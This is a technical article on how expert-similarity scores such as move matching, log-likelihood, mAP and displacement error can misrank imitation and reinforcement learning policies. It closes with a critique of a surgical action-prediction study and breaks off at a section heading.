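# Expert-Similarity Metrics and Their Bias in Comparisons of Imitation and Reinforcement Learning

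## Imitation learning, reinforcement learning and the scores used to compare them

An expert-similarity score measures how closely a trained system's behaviour matches what an expert did in the same situation. Researchers use such scores to evaluate programs that plan a car's path, predict a surgeon's next action, choose chess moves or operate a phone. The scores are easy to compute because the only reference they require is a recording of the expert. But a recording shows one course of action, and many tasks allow several good ones, so a system that does the task well in a different way gets a lower score.

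Imitation learning trains a system to repeat what an expert did. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains it by trial and error to collect reward, which does not by itself keep its behaviour close to the expert's. When researchers compare the two methods, a similarity score may therefore favour imitation learning for reasons that have little to do with how well either system performs.

### States, actions and rewards

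When a driver comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road, the *state* is everything relevant about the situation at that moment, including the positions and speeds of the car, the cyclist and any oncoming traffic. An *action* is what the driver does next, such as braking or pulling out to overtake. A *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state. It is written π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s, so a driver who overtakes in seven out of ten such situations has π(overtake | s) = 0.7. In a trained system, the policy is usually a neural network.

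After each action the state changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance, and the learner receives a number called the *reward*. A designer might give the driver one point for every second of progress and take away 100 for a collision. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from some starting state onward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

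$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

With γ = 0.9, a collision ten steps ahead still subtracts about 35 points, far more than the driver loses by waiting briefly behind the cyclist. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025), a paper on automated theorem proving, makes the general point in its introduction to RL that a high reward later can matter more than mediocre rewards now.

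### Training by imitation and training by reward

Imitation learning starts from *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of states together with the expert's actions in them. Its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, is ordinary supervised prediction. The network receives a recorded state, and training adjusts it to give more probability to the action that the expert took there. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, a survey of imitation methods, write the loss as the expected negative log-probability of the expert's action:

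$$L_{BC}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{expert}}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

If the policy gives probability 0.8 to the action in the recording, the loss on that example is 0.22. If it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Over many recordings of the same situation, the loss is lowest when the policy matches the experts' frequencies. If experts overtook in 70 cases out of 100, the policy with the lowest loss overtakes with probability 0.7, regardless of the consequences of overtaking.

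The loss depends on the form of the model's output. In driving, according to Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, models that output a path as coordinates usually minimise a distance to the expert's path, and models that output discrete tokens minimise the log-probability loss above. In both kinds of model, a small error can carry the policy into a state that the demonstrations never covered, where it errs again and drifts further away. Freund, Sarafian and Kraus (2023) describe this as compounding errors in *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning*.

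*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a policy on that reward. The reward function is not unique, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

Reinforcement learning proper takes the reward as given and looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

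The subscript π means that the average is over the states and actions that the policy itself produces, whereas the cloning loss averages over the expert's. The reinforcement learning objective does not include an expert. In policy gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, the learner tries actions, observes the returns that follow, and makes the actions with better returns more probable.

In practice, the two families mix. Yang and colleagues describe RL for driving mainly as a later stage of training that refines a policy already learned from demonstrations, often with a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy. A comparison labelled "imitation against RL" may therefore compare imitation alone with imitation followed by RL, and any such penalty limits how far the second policy can stray from the expert. Conversely, adversarial imitation learning runs an RL algorithm, but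 its reward comes from a classifier that learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The families differ in the source of their training signal. According to Freund and colleagues, RL is guided by feedback from the environment, while imitation is guided only by the agent's ability to reproduce the expert.

### Scores for similarity to the expert

The plainest similarity score is the *top-1 match*. For each of N recorded states, take the action to which the policy gives the highest probability and check whether it equals the recorded action a_i:

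$$\text{match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_a \pi(a \mid s_i) = a_i\right]$$

Chess researchers call this move-matching accuracy. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) defines it as the fraction of the model's top moves that match the human's move in the same position, and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard metric for the emulation of human play. The score suits that purpose because the program is meant to predict what a person would do. Using a match rate to measure skill is a problem. Monroe and colleagues report their chess engine's playing strength separately, in Elo points, a rating based on game results.

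A top-1 match throws away most of what the policy outputs. Suppose that the recorded driver overtook, and that two policies both prefer to wait. One gives overtaking a probability of 0.49, the other 0.01. Both score zero on this example. The *log-likelihood* of the recorded action distinguishes them:

$$\text{log-likelihood} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The first policy scores −0.71 here and the second −4.61. Many papers report this score as *perplexity*, the exponential of the negative average, for which lower is better. A policy that gives every recorded action a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. *Maia-2* (2024), a paper on a model of human chess, adds perplexity to its match rates on the grounds that small gains in top-1 accuracy can hide larger gains in prediction. The average log-probability is also the behaviour-cloning loss with its sign reversed,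 so a cloned policy trains on the same quantity that the test measures.

Some tasks involve several actions at once. In one frame of surgical video, one instrument may hold the gallbladder while another cuts, so the model outputs a confidence for every possible action and more than one can be correct. The usual score is then *mean average precision* (mAP). Nwoye and Padoy (2022), in *Data Splits and Metrics for Method Benchmarking on Surgical Action Triplet Datasets*, set it out for CholecT50, a dataset of 50 gallbladder removals with 100 classes of action, each a combination of instrument, verb and target. For a single class, pick a confidence threshold and treat every frame above it as a prediction that the action is present. *Precision* is the share of those predictions that are right. *Recall* is the share of the true occurrences that the predictions catch. A lower threshold catches more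 occurrences and usually lets in more false alarms. *Average precision* (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, which scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, a function in a widely used programming library, computes as a sum over thresholds. The mean over all C classes gives mAP:

$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n \qquad\qquad mAP = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} AP_c$$

If a model ranks four frames by confidence and only the first and third show the action, the first frame brings recall to 0.5 at a precision of 1, and the third brings recall to 1 at a precision of two thirds. AP is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or 0.83. Every class has the same weight in the mean, so an action that surgeons rarely perform affects mAP as much as one they perform constantly. The labels in CholecT50 describe what each frame shows, so mAP measures recognition there. When a model has to forecast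 the surgeon's next action, mAP measures similarity to the expert, because only the action the surgeon took next counts as correct.

For paths, similarity is a matter of distance. *PAVE* (2025), a driving dataset, requires a model to output five seconds of future positions at 20 per second, 100 points in all, and compares them with the positions that the vehicle went on to occupy. *Average displacement error* (ADE) is the mean distance over the H points, and *final displacement error* (FDE) is the distance at the last one:

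$$ADE = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \lVert \hat{p}_i - p_i \rVert \qquad\qquad FDE = \lVert \hat{p}_H - p_H \rVert$$

Here p_i is the recorded position and p̂_i the planned one, and a lower value means greater similarity. If the recorded driver kept to 10 metres per second and the plan follows the same lane at 8, the gap grows by 2 metres every second. After five seconds, FDE is 10 metres and ADE is about 5. A plan that went at 12 metres per second would get the same scores, even if a cyclist were just ahead. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, observe that such scores take human driving as the ground truth and so turn planning into an imitation task.

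### Scores for the outcome

An outcome score measures what the policy achieved, without comparing it to the recording of the expert. In chess, the score can be the number of games won or the Elo rating calculated from them. For driving, Hu and colleagues list route completion, the percentage of the route that the car covers, and the driving score, which is route completion reduced by a penalty for collisions and similar faults. They also list the success rate, the share of trips that reach the goal within a time limit, and the average distance between infractions. In medicine, the natural outcome is the patient's survival or recovery.

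The return is also an outcome score if the reward captures what people want from the task, but that is a big assumption. A reinforcement learner trains on its reward, so testing it on the same reward gives it much the same advantage that a likelihood test gives a clone.

### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Evaluations also differ in whether the policy's actions are carried out. In *open-loop* evaluation, researchers show the policy each recorded state in turn and score the action it chooses without carrying it out. Suppose again that the recorded driver overtook the cyclist and that the policy would have braked. The next state still shows the car in the opposite lane, because the human driver steered it there. In *closed-loop* evaluation, the car brakes, either in a simulator or on a real road. It drops back behind the cyclist, and the policy has to choose its next action from there.

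Similarity scores are usually used in open-loop tests and outcome scores in closed-loop ones, but not always. Hu and colleagues, for example, count collision rate among the open-loop measures. Researchers can estimate it by laying a planned path over the recorded traffic and checking for collisions, which assumes that the other drivers would have done the same whatever the car did. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, combines the two kinds of test. The tested car moves freely in a simulator, while the surrounding vehicles replay recorded trajectories without reacting to it.

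Researchers have good reasons to stay with open-loop tests. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of one closed-loop driving benchmark, acknowledges that replaying expert data takes few resources and needs no simulator, and adds that closed-loop driving tests are confined to simulation for safety. A fixed set of recordings also gives the same policy the same score every time. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that closed-loop results vary with chance events in the simulator and require far more computation. Simulators also differ from real roads and, according to *DriveE2E*, often depend on hand-made scenarios and on simulated road users whose reactions may be unrealistic. Closed-loop testing is even harder in medicine. A policy that recommends drug doses can be tested on thousands of past cases, but a true closed-loop test would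 mean treating patients with it.

In their table of what each protocol can support, Guan and colleagues write that open-loop replay of recordings can measure fidelity of imitation at scale. They add that replay alone cannot establish whether a policy recovers from its own mistakes, or whether a different safe path would have been better.

Benchmarks mainly serve to rank methods, and a flawed score can still rank them correctly. ADE, for example, might misjudge every driving policy by a similar amount and leave their order intact. The question is therefore when the policy more similar to the expert would rank lower on outcomes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) examines a version of this question on two driving benchmarks. In a comparison of imitation with RL, scattered reversals would amount to noise. A bias requires that most reversals place reinforcement learners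 lower on similarity than their results deserve. A low match rate alone cannot establish this, because a policy that has found another good way to do the task can depart from the expert as often as one that is simply worse.

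## Why matching the expert and doing the task well can come apart

When a policy takes the same action as a competent expert, the action is probably good. When it takes a different action, the comparison does not show whether that action is good or bad. For example, someone can turn on a phone's Wi-Fi by opening the settings app or by pulling down the menu at the top of the screen. If the recorded expert opened the settings app, a policy that pulls down the menu scores zero, the same as a policy that opens the calculator.

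Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study the same problem for written answers in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. A maths question can have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach or only in wording, and a demonstration contains one of them. The learner has to produce a single correct solution, without needing to match how often the expert would have written each one.

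### Partially verifiable rewards

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, a paper on programs that operate phones and websites, give this asymmetry a formal definition. For each state s, let A\*(s) be the set of valid actions, meaning those that correctly advance the task. Let ã(s) be the one action in the recording, which they assume is valid. A policy earns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else:

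$$\tilde r(s,a) = \mathbf{1}\{a = \tilde a(s)\}$$

This reward is *partially verifiable* if an action that scores 1 must be valid, but an action that scores 0 may also be valid. The definition applies to both training and testing, because the same rule can be the reward in reinforcement learning and the match score in a benchmark.

Matching the expert is evidence of a correct action only if the recording is accurate. Yang, Wu and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 20% in the action types and screen coordinates of AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks. A policy that reproduces one of those errors gets full credit for it.

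They call the probability that a policy gives to valid actions other than the recorded one its *off-demo validity mass*:

$$\eta_\pi(s) = \pi\big(A^*(s) \setminus \{\tilde a(s)\} \mid s\big)$$

The policy then takes a valid action in state s with probability π(ã(s) | s) + η(s). The average of the first term over the recorded states is the match score M. This score is a softer version of the top-1 match because it includes the probability of the recorded action even when the policy prefers another. If η is the average of the second term, the policy acts validly with probability M + η, but a benchmark with one recorded action per state measures only M.

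Yang, Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task that has a single decision and three possible actions: the recorded action, a valid alternative, and one that causes failure.

| | Recorded action | Valid alternative | Invalid action | Match score M | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Policy B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Policy B succeeds far less often than policy A, but someone who saw only the match scores would choose B because its score is twice as high. Compared with A, B gives 0.6 less probability to the valid alternative, 0.2 more to the recorded action, and 0.4 more to the action that fails.

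The reversal depends on the two policies having different values of η. If both gave the valid alternative the same probability, the one with the higher match score would also succeed more often. A match score that gives no credit for alternatives can therefore still rank policies correctly if η is about the same for every policy. That assumption is doubtful when comparing a clone with a reinforcement learner, because only cloning pushes a policy towards the expert's way of doing the task.

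Many RL methods limit the difference by penalizing a policy for moving away from a reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the recorded action a probability of at least 1 − δ. Suppose also that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most k in every state. Yang, Wu and colleagues prove that η is then at most δ + √(k/2). With δ = 0.1 and k = 0.02, this bound is 0.2, so a benchmark could fail to credit at most a fifth of the policy's choices. RL without such a penalty has no such limit.

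### From single steps to whole tasks

Most tasks take many steps, and a good score per step has to translate into finishing the task. Let J be the probability that the policy completes the task within H steps. If the reward is 1 for completion and 0 otherwise, without discounting, this is also the expected return. Yang, Wu and colleagues prove the following lower bound:

$$J \;\ge\; 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

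The term in brackets is the average probability of an invalid action in the recorded states. C measures the mismatch between the states the policy visits and the recorded ones. It is the largest value, over all states and steps, of the probability that the policy is in that state at that step divided by the state's share of the recordings.

The proof needs two assumptions. An attempt can fail only if the policy takes at least one invalid action, and the policy never visits a state that is absent from the recordings. Let E_t be the event that the action at step t is invalid. Every failed attempt includes at least one of these events, so the probability of failure is no greater than the probability that at least one of them occurs. By the union bound, that probability is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent:

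$$1 - J \;\le\; P(E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_H) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} P(E_t)$$

P(E_t) is the average probability of an invalid action over the states that the policy visits at step t. No state is more than C times as frequent there as in the recordings. The average is therefore at most C times the average over the recorded states:

$$P(E_t) \;\le\; C \cdot (1 - M - \eta)$$

Adding up the H steps gives 1 − J ≤ H·C·(1 − M − η), which rearranges to the bound.

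If a task has one step, one valid action and test states that resemble the recorded ones, then H and C are 1, η is 0, and the bound reduces to J ≥ M. A question with a single correct answer is close to this case, so a match score measures success on it well.

The bound soon becomes uninformative as tasks get longer. With 20 steps, C = 1 and invalid actions 10% of the time, it gives J ≥ 1 − 20 × 0.1 = −1, which is true of every policy. The actual success rate could be about 12%, if errors are independent and each one ends the attempt, or close to 100%, if the policy can always go back and try again. The bound guarantees a 50% success rate over 20 steps only if at most 2.5% of actions are invalid.

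Assuming C = 1 is also generous, because it requires the policy to visit states in exactly the recorded proportions at every step. Suppose the recordings cover a single task with 20 steps, each showing a different screen. Each screen makes up a twentieth of the recordings, but a policy identical to the expert reaches it with probability 1 at the matching step. C is therefore 20 even for that policy, and H·C is 400. A version of the bound that compared the policy's states with the recorded states separately at each step would avoid this.

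The assumption that the policy stays within the recorded states is harder to repair. One stray tap can open a screen that no demonstration contains, and the bound then gives no information. Policies reach such screens mostly when something has gone wrong, which is also when their next actions most affect the outcome. The bound still lists the quantities involved. Replaying recordings measures M, but C and η can differ between policies without affecting M.

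### Experts who choose differently

In the example with policies A and B, one policy was clearly worse. A match score can also separate policies that are equally good. Suppose that three actions serve a task equally well, and that experts choose them in 50%, 30% and 20% of cases. All the policies in this table succeed every time:

| Policy | Match score | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses the commonest action | 0.50 | −∞ |
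| Copies the experts' mix | 0.38 | −1.03 |
| Always chooses the rarest action | 0.20 | −∞ |

The 0.38 is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², the chance that two independent draws from the experts' mix of actions agree. An expert from the same group would also score 0.38 when tested against a colleague's recordings. Log-likelihood ranks the first two rows in the opposite order. Copying the mix gets the best possible value, while a policy that always chooses one action gives the other actions zero probability and gets an infinitely bad score as soon as one of them appears in the recordings.

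A well-trained clone reproduces the experts' mix of actions, so it gets the best possible log-likelihood. Its most probable action is also the experts' most common one, so it scores 0.50 on a top-1 test, the highest score any policy can get. A reinforcement learner rewarded for completing the task gets the same reward for all three actions. If it settles on one of them by chance, its expected match score is one third, about 17 percentage points below the clone's, even though the clone does the task no better.

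Methods that learn from demonstrations can lose points in this way too. Joshi and colleagues describe a learner that starts with a list of candidate rules about which answers are correct. It gives the answer whose supporting rules have the greatest total weight, then sees a demonstration of some correct answer, but isn't told whether its own was correct. It discards every rule that would reject the demonstrated answer. Among the remaining rules, it doubles the weight of those that would have rejected its own answer. With N candidate rules and demonstrations that are always correct, it makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or ten for 1,024 rules. It never tries to estimate which correct answer the expert prefers, so it could be right almost every time and still have a low match rate. A match score penalises any method that departs from the expert's habits, including RL with an outcome reward.

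When the score is a distance, differences between experts can cause a worse problem. Suppose drivers pass an obstacle 2 metres to the left or 2 metres to the right, equally often. A plan to pass on one side matches half the recordings exactly and is 4 metres from the other half, so its squared errors are 0 and 16, which average 8. A plan that goes straight into the obstacle is 2 metres from every recording, so its average squared error is 4. A network trained to minimise squared error would drive into the obstacle, and a test that used squared error would score that plan above both safe ones.

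The result depends on the measure. Average displacement error uses plain distance, so the plan that collides and the two safe plans tie at 2 metres. If 60% of drivers went left, a plan 0.4 metres left of the centre would have the lowest squared error, and it would still hit any obstacle that extends that far from the centre. But the safe path on the left would have the lowest average distance. A model that outputs a probability distribution can avoid the problem by giving half its probability to each side. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, note that this ability to represent several strategies is the usual argument for generative models such as diffusion policies in robotics.

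### Four causes

These examples have several causes, which can occur separately. The most obvious is *uncredited alternatives*, the valid actions that η measures. They can distort the score even on a task with a single decision, where there is no chance to drift from the expert. A benchmark that listed every valid action in every state would remove this cause.

Such a list would not solve the problem of testing only on the expert's states. In an open-loop test, a clone that would slowly drift out of its lane is never tested in the states that drifting would lead to. A reinforcement learner trained to return to the lane gets no credit for doing so, because the recorded driver hardly ever left it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) states more generally that low imitation error does not guarantee closed-loop success, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that come up during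 execution. It recommends full-task trials alongside the loss on held-out demonstrations.

A match score also can't show that a policy is better than the expert, because the highest possible score is complete agreement. Suppose that an expert makes the wrong choice in 10% of states. A policy that copies every choice gets a perfect match score, while a policy that always chooses correctly scores at most 0.90. Imitation theory commonly measures success relative to the expert, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, stress that this expert need not be optimal. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, define a learner's shortfall as the demonstrator's value minus its own. They note that the shortfall can be negative, so this measure, unlike a match score, can show that a learner has outperformed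 the demonstrator.

How much the ceiling matters depends on the kind of errors that experts make. Chakraborty and Ma consider a demonstrator who chooses between two answers and picks the correct one slightly more than half the time. If the demonstrator is right 60% of the time, a policy that copies the demonstrator's proportions is also right 60% of the time, while a policy that always gives the more common answer is right every time. The match score ranks the two policies correctly, giving the first 0.52 and the second 0.60. A learner can therefore beat a noisy expert using only the expert's demonstrations, although it needs more of them as the split between the two answers gets closer to even. Errors that most experts share are a bigger problem. If 60% of the recordings contained the wrong answer, a policy that always gave that answer would have the highest match score but never succeed.

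The remaining cause is *metric alignment*, the advantage a method has when its training objective is the same as, or close to, the test score. A clone has this advantage when the test is log-likelihood, and so does a path model trained on distance to the human path when the test is displacement error.

Reinforcement learning can have this advantage too. Yang, Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward programs for matching the recorded action, and the resulting programs matched the recordings more often than programs with supervised training alone. If a benchmark used that score to compare such a program with an ordinary clone, it would favour the RL program, because the score is closer to that program's training objective than to the clone's, which is log-probability. If the test is instead the reinforcement learner's own reward and that reward omits something important, such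 as passenger comfort, a clone that learned to drive comfortably from its demonstrations gets no credit for it.

Alignment between a method's training objective and the score is harmless when the score measures success at the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if the goal is to predict the expert's choices, the imitation loss and the task's cost function may be the same. The score can differ from success when it gives no credit for good alternatives to the expert's choices, when the expert makes errors, or when the method reaches unfamiliar states. Alignment then helps determine which method benefits. The comparison is therefore biased towards imitation only if the score doesn't match success and the RL method was trained on something other than that score.

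### When agreement guarantees good results

A well-known theorem supports the use of match scores. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of imitation errors grows at most with the square of the length of the task. Suppose that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, that the policy takes a different one with probability ε in the expert's states, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps:

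$$\text{cost}(\pi) \;\le\; \text{cost}(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The policy makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, it never recovers and incurs the full loss of 1 on each of the T − t + 1 remaining steps. Each of these probabilities is at most ε, and the remaining steps sum to T(T + 1)/2 over all t, so the expected loss is at most T²ε. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound on the extra loss is 4, and the sum in the derivation is about 2. This quadratic growth in task length is the worst case of *compounding error*.

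If the outcome is simply success or failure, a failed attempt counts as a loss of 1 however early it went wrong, and the policy's average loss is at most Tε. Foster and colleagues give a general bound proportional to the range of the total reward times the number of steps times the error rate. For a success rate, the result follows directly from the union bound. The policy stays in the expert's states until it first departs from the expert, so the chance that it departs at any of the T steps is at most Tε. Since every departure is already counted as a failure, the bound doesn't depend on C or on any assumption about where the policy goes afterwards.

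The guarantee is strong when agreement is nearly perfect. A policy that matches such an expert 99.9% of the time has a success rate within 2 percentage points of the expert's over 20 steps. None of the causes above can make it much worse than the expert, and the test can be run without a simulator. But at 90% agreement, Tε is 2, which guarantees nothing because two success rates can't differ by more than 1. To guarantee a success rate within 10 points of the expert's, a policy needs 99.5% agreement over 20 steps and 99.9% over 100.

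Agreement that high is often impossible when there are many valid alternatives. If experts split 50/30/20 among three good actions, no policy can match more than half of their choices, and the theorem's assumption of a consistent expert also fails. The theorem limits how much worse than the expert a policy with high agreement can be, but it does not imply that a policy with low agreement is worse at all. It therefore cannot be used to compare two policies that match the expert 55% and 60% of the time, whichever of them is the clone.

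For tasks where the expert behaves consistently, a bound that grows with the square of T can overstate the extra cost. Ross and colleagues confirm that some problems reach this bound, but show that the extra cost is much smaller when mistakes are easy to undo. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches. With u = 2, 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, that is 0.4, compared with 4 under the original bound. To train for those states, they proposed DAgger, which runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in each state that it reached, and retrains on all the data collected so far. For evaluation, too, a match rate in the policy's own states is better evidence than an equal match rate on recordings, but measuring it requires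 an expert who can answer questions about new situations.

Foster and colleagues further weaken the case for inevitable compounding. They study cloning with the log-probability loss when the expert is deterministic and the network can represent its behaviour. If the network uses the same parameters at every step and the total reward stays within a fixed range, the number of demonstrations needed does not grow with the length of the task. They analyse whole trajectories, which gives a tighter bound than adding up separate errors at each step. They tested the prediction by cloning RL-trained experts in Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and BeamRider, an Atari game, at different task lengths. As the tasks grew longer, the clone's shortfall relative to the total reward available stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider. A good clone may therefore perform well in closed-loop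 use, and a high similarity score does not by itself indicate a fragile policy.

These reassuring results rely on a kind of agreement with the expert that is hard to achieve when actions are continuous. A chess program can choose exactly the same move as an expert, but a learned steering angle will nearly always differ a little from the recorded one. Simchowitz and colleagues show that such small differences can lead to large errors, even in control problems where the expert is smooth and consistent and the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially fast. In the problems they construct, a smooth policy that always gives the same output in the same state can make larger errors during execution than on the demonstrations, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The result holds for every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including *offline*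 reinforcement learning, which trains on stored data without trying anything out.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one such system, and a clone trained on squared error drifted steadily further from the expert's path. A controller that did nothing made larger errors at first, but they did not build up, and it ended with better results than any of the learned policies. The system is a worst case built for the proof, and how much error builds up depends on how the policy works. Diffusion policies did better than the plain clone, and executing several predicted actions at a time (action chunking) reduced the error further. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are varied enough and the expert's control corrects disturbances. Without such conditions, a small average distance from recorded steering or arm movements is much weaker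 evidence of good performance than a small error rate on discrete choices.

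## Surgical action prediction: the comparison that reported the bias

In *When Imitation Learning outperforms Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Action Planning*, Boels, Robertshaw and colleagues (2025) found that imitation learning (IL) predicted a surgeon's next actions better than three forms of reinforcement learning (RL). They attributed part of the result to the test, arguing that scoring predictions against an expert's recorded actions "systematically favors IL over potentially valid RL policies" that differ from the demonstrations. Their experiment gives this claim little support, mainly because they had trained the RL policies to match the surgeon too.

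Boels and colleagues posted the paper in July 2025 and revised it in August and October. A workshop at the medical imaging conference MICCAI accepted the October version, which has the same results and claim as the July version.

### The forecasting task

The videos come from CholecT50, a dataset of 50 gallbladder removals. *Rendezvous* (Nwoye, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes how two surgeons marked the start and end of each action and labelled its instrument, verb and target. A third clinician settled disagreements over labels. Six instruments, ten verbs and fifteen targets allow 900 combinations, of which about 300 occurred. Clinicians merged those with the same meaning, rated the combinations for how possible and useful they were in this operation, and kept 100.

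The dataset, sampled at one frame per second, has 100,863 frames and 161,005 labels, and the labels are spread very unevenly. A grasper retracts the gallbladder in 48,628 frames, and a hook dissects it in 29,292. Bipolar forceps grasp the cystic plate, a layer of tissue between the gallbladder and the liver, in only eight frames.

Boels and colleagues trained on 40 of the videos and tested on the other ten, which contain 21,895 frames. A frame can show up to three actions at once. The model uses the video so far to give a confidence for each of the 100 action classes, both for the current frame and for moments up to 20 seconds ahead. They tested the model open-loop, scoring its predictions against the surgeon's recorded actions by mean average precision (mAP).

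Surgeons can dissect the gallbladder with a hook, scissors, a grasper, bipolar forceps or an irrigator, and each has its own label. A model that predicts scissors when the surgeon used the hook gets no credit for that triplet. But the hook accounts for 96% of the labels for dissecting the gallbladder, so the surgeons seldom chose another instrument at this step. The labels are also coarse. Two surgeons who pull the gallbladder in different directions get the same label, so the score ignores many differences in technique.

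### DARIL and the three RL variants

The imitation model is called DARIL, for Dual-task Autoregressive Imitation Learning. An image network first turns each frame into a list of 1,024 numbers, known as an embedding. One part of DARIL uses the embeddings to recognise the current actions. Another part, built on the architecture of the early language model GPT-2, reads the last 20 frames and predicts the actions that come next. Training minimises the sum of four losses:

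$$L = L_{\text{current}} + L_{\text{next}} + L_{\text{embed}} + L_{\text{phase}}$$

The first two are behaviour-cloning losses on the current and next actions. The others train the model to predict the next frame's embedding and to recognise the phase of the operation.

For the reinforcement learners, the state is a sequence of frame embeddings and the action is the set of triplets that the policy predicts. Boels and colleagues based the reward on the cosine similarity between the predicted and recorded actions. The three variants use it differently:

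- *Direct video RL* applies two standard policy gradient algorithms, PPO and A2C, to the recorded videos.
- *World-model RL* first trains a network to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. PPO then trains a policy on these predicted states, without returning to the video at each step.
- *Inverse RL* infers a reward from the surgeons' behaviour and uses it to adjust DARIL. To show the reward model what bad behaviour looks like, Boels and colleagues sampled actions that differed from the surgeon's.

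### DARIL's lead

All figures in the table are mAP for complete triplets, in per cent:

| Method | Current frame | 1 second ahead | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARIL | 34.6 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 29.2 |
| DARIL with inverse RL | 33.1 | 32.1 | 29.6 | 28.1 |
| DARIL with direct video RL | 33.2 | 22.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 |
| World-model RL | 33.1 | 14.0 | 9.1 | 3.1 |

DARIL is a reasonable but not exceptional baseline. *A Closed-Form Temporal Readout for Surgical Triplet Recognition* (2026) lists scores from 25.3% to more than 40% for recognising the current action on CholecT50. These scores are mean average precision (mAP), which can differ widely from accuracy. *Surg-R1* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that got the triplets right 51.7% of the time on CholecT50 but had an mAP of only 16.2%. The 15.9% for direct video RL therefore does not mean that it was right about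 one time in six.

The 1.1-point difference between DARIL and the inverse RL version at ten seconds is too small to interpret, because rare classes alone can produce a difference nearly that large. Nwoye and Padoy report average precisions of 91.1% and 1.8% for two recognition models on one class, irrigation of the cystic pedicle, which has 29 labels in the whole dataset. A difference that large in one class out of 100 moves the mean by 0.9 points. Nwoye and Padoy recommend rotating the test set through five groups of ten videos, partly because a single group can lack some classes. Boels and colleagues used only the first group.

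The other two differences are far larger. Boels and colleagues attribute them partly to the demonstrations, which they consider already near-optimal for the evaluation metrics. On their account, RL finds valid alternatives through exploration, but the test counts these as errors because it rewards expert-like behaviour.

### A reward for copying the surgeon

For this explanation to work, the RL policies would need a reason to prefer alternatives to the surgeon's actions. Their reward gave them the opposite. Write the actions in one frame as a list of 100 ones and zeros, â for the prediction and a for the recording. Their cosine similarity is

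$$\cos(\hat a, a) = \frac{\hat a \cdot a}{\lVert \hat a \rVert \, \lVert a \rVert}$$

Suppose the surgeon retracts the gallbladder with a grasper and dissects it with a hook. A policy that predicts both actions gets a reward of 1. If it predicts the retraction but replaces the hook with scissors, the reward falls to 0.5. The reward is also 0.5 if the policy replaces the dissection with a premature cut through the cystic artery. A harmless alternative and a dangerous mistake get the same reward, just as they get the same test score, so training discourages both.

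Inverse RL could in principle have learned a reward that was more tolerant of departures from the surgeon's actions. But its examples of bad behaviour were actions that differed from the surgeon's, so it could not learn to separate good departures from bad ones.

An RL policy that still favoured valid alternatives after such training would have failed to learn its objective. The paper reports only mAP, but Boels and colleagues could check for this failure by computing the cosine reward of all four methods on the test videos. If DARIL also had the highest reward, the RL policies would have done worse than DARIL at the task they were trained for.

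mAP still aligns somewhat with DARIL's training, because it depends on the confidences for all 100 classes, which DARIL's log-probability loss trains directly. A policy that maximises expected cosine similarity does best by predicting the most likely actions, and gains little from learning when a rare one becomes slightly more probable. This could lower its mAP considerably, but the drop would come from how it handles rare classes and would not show whether it predicts valid alternatives.

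### The gap after one second

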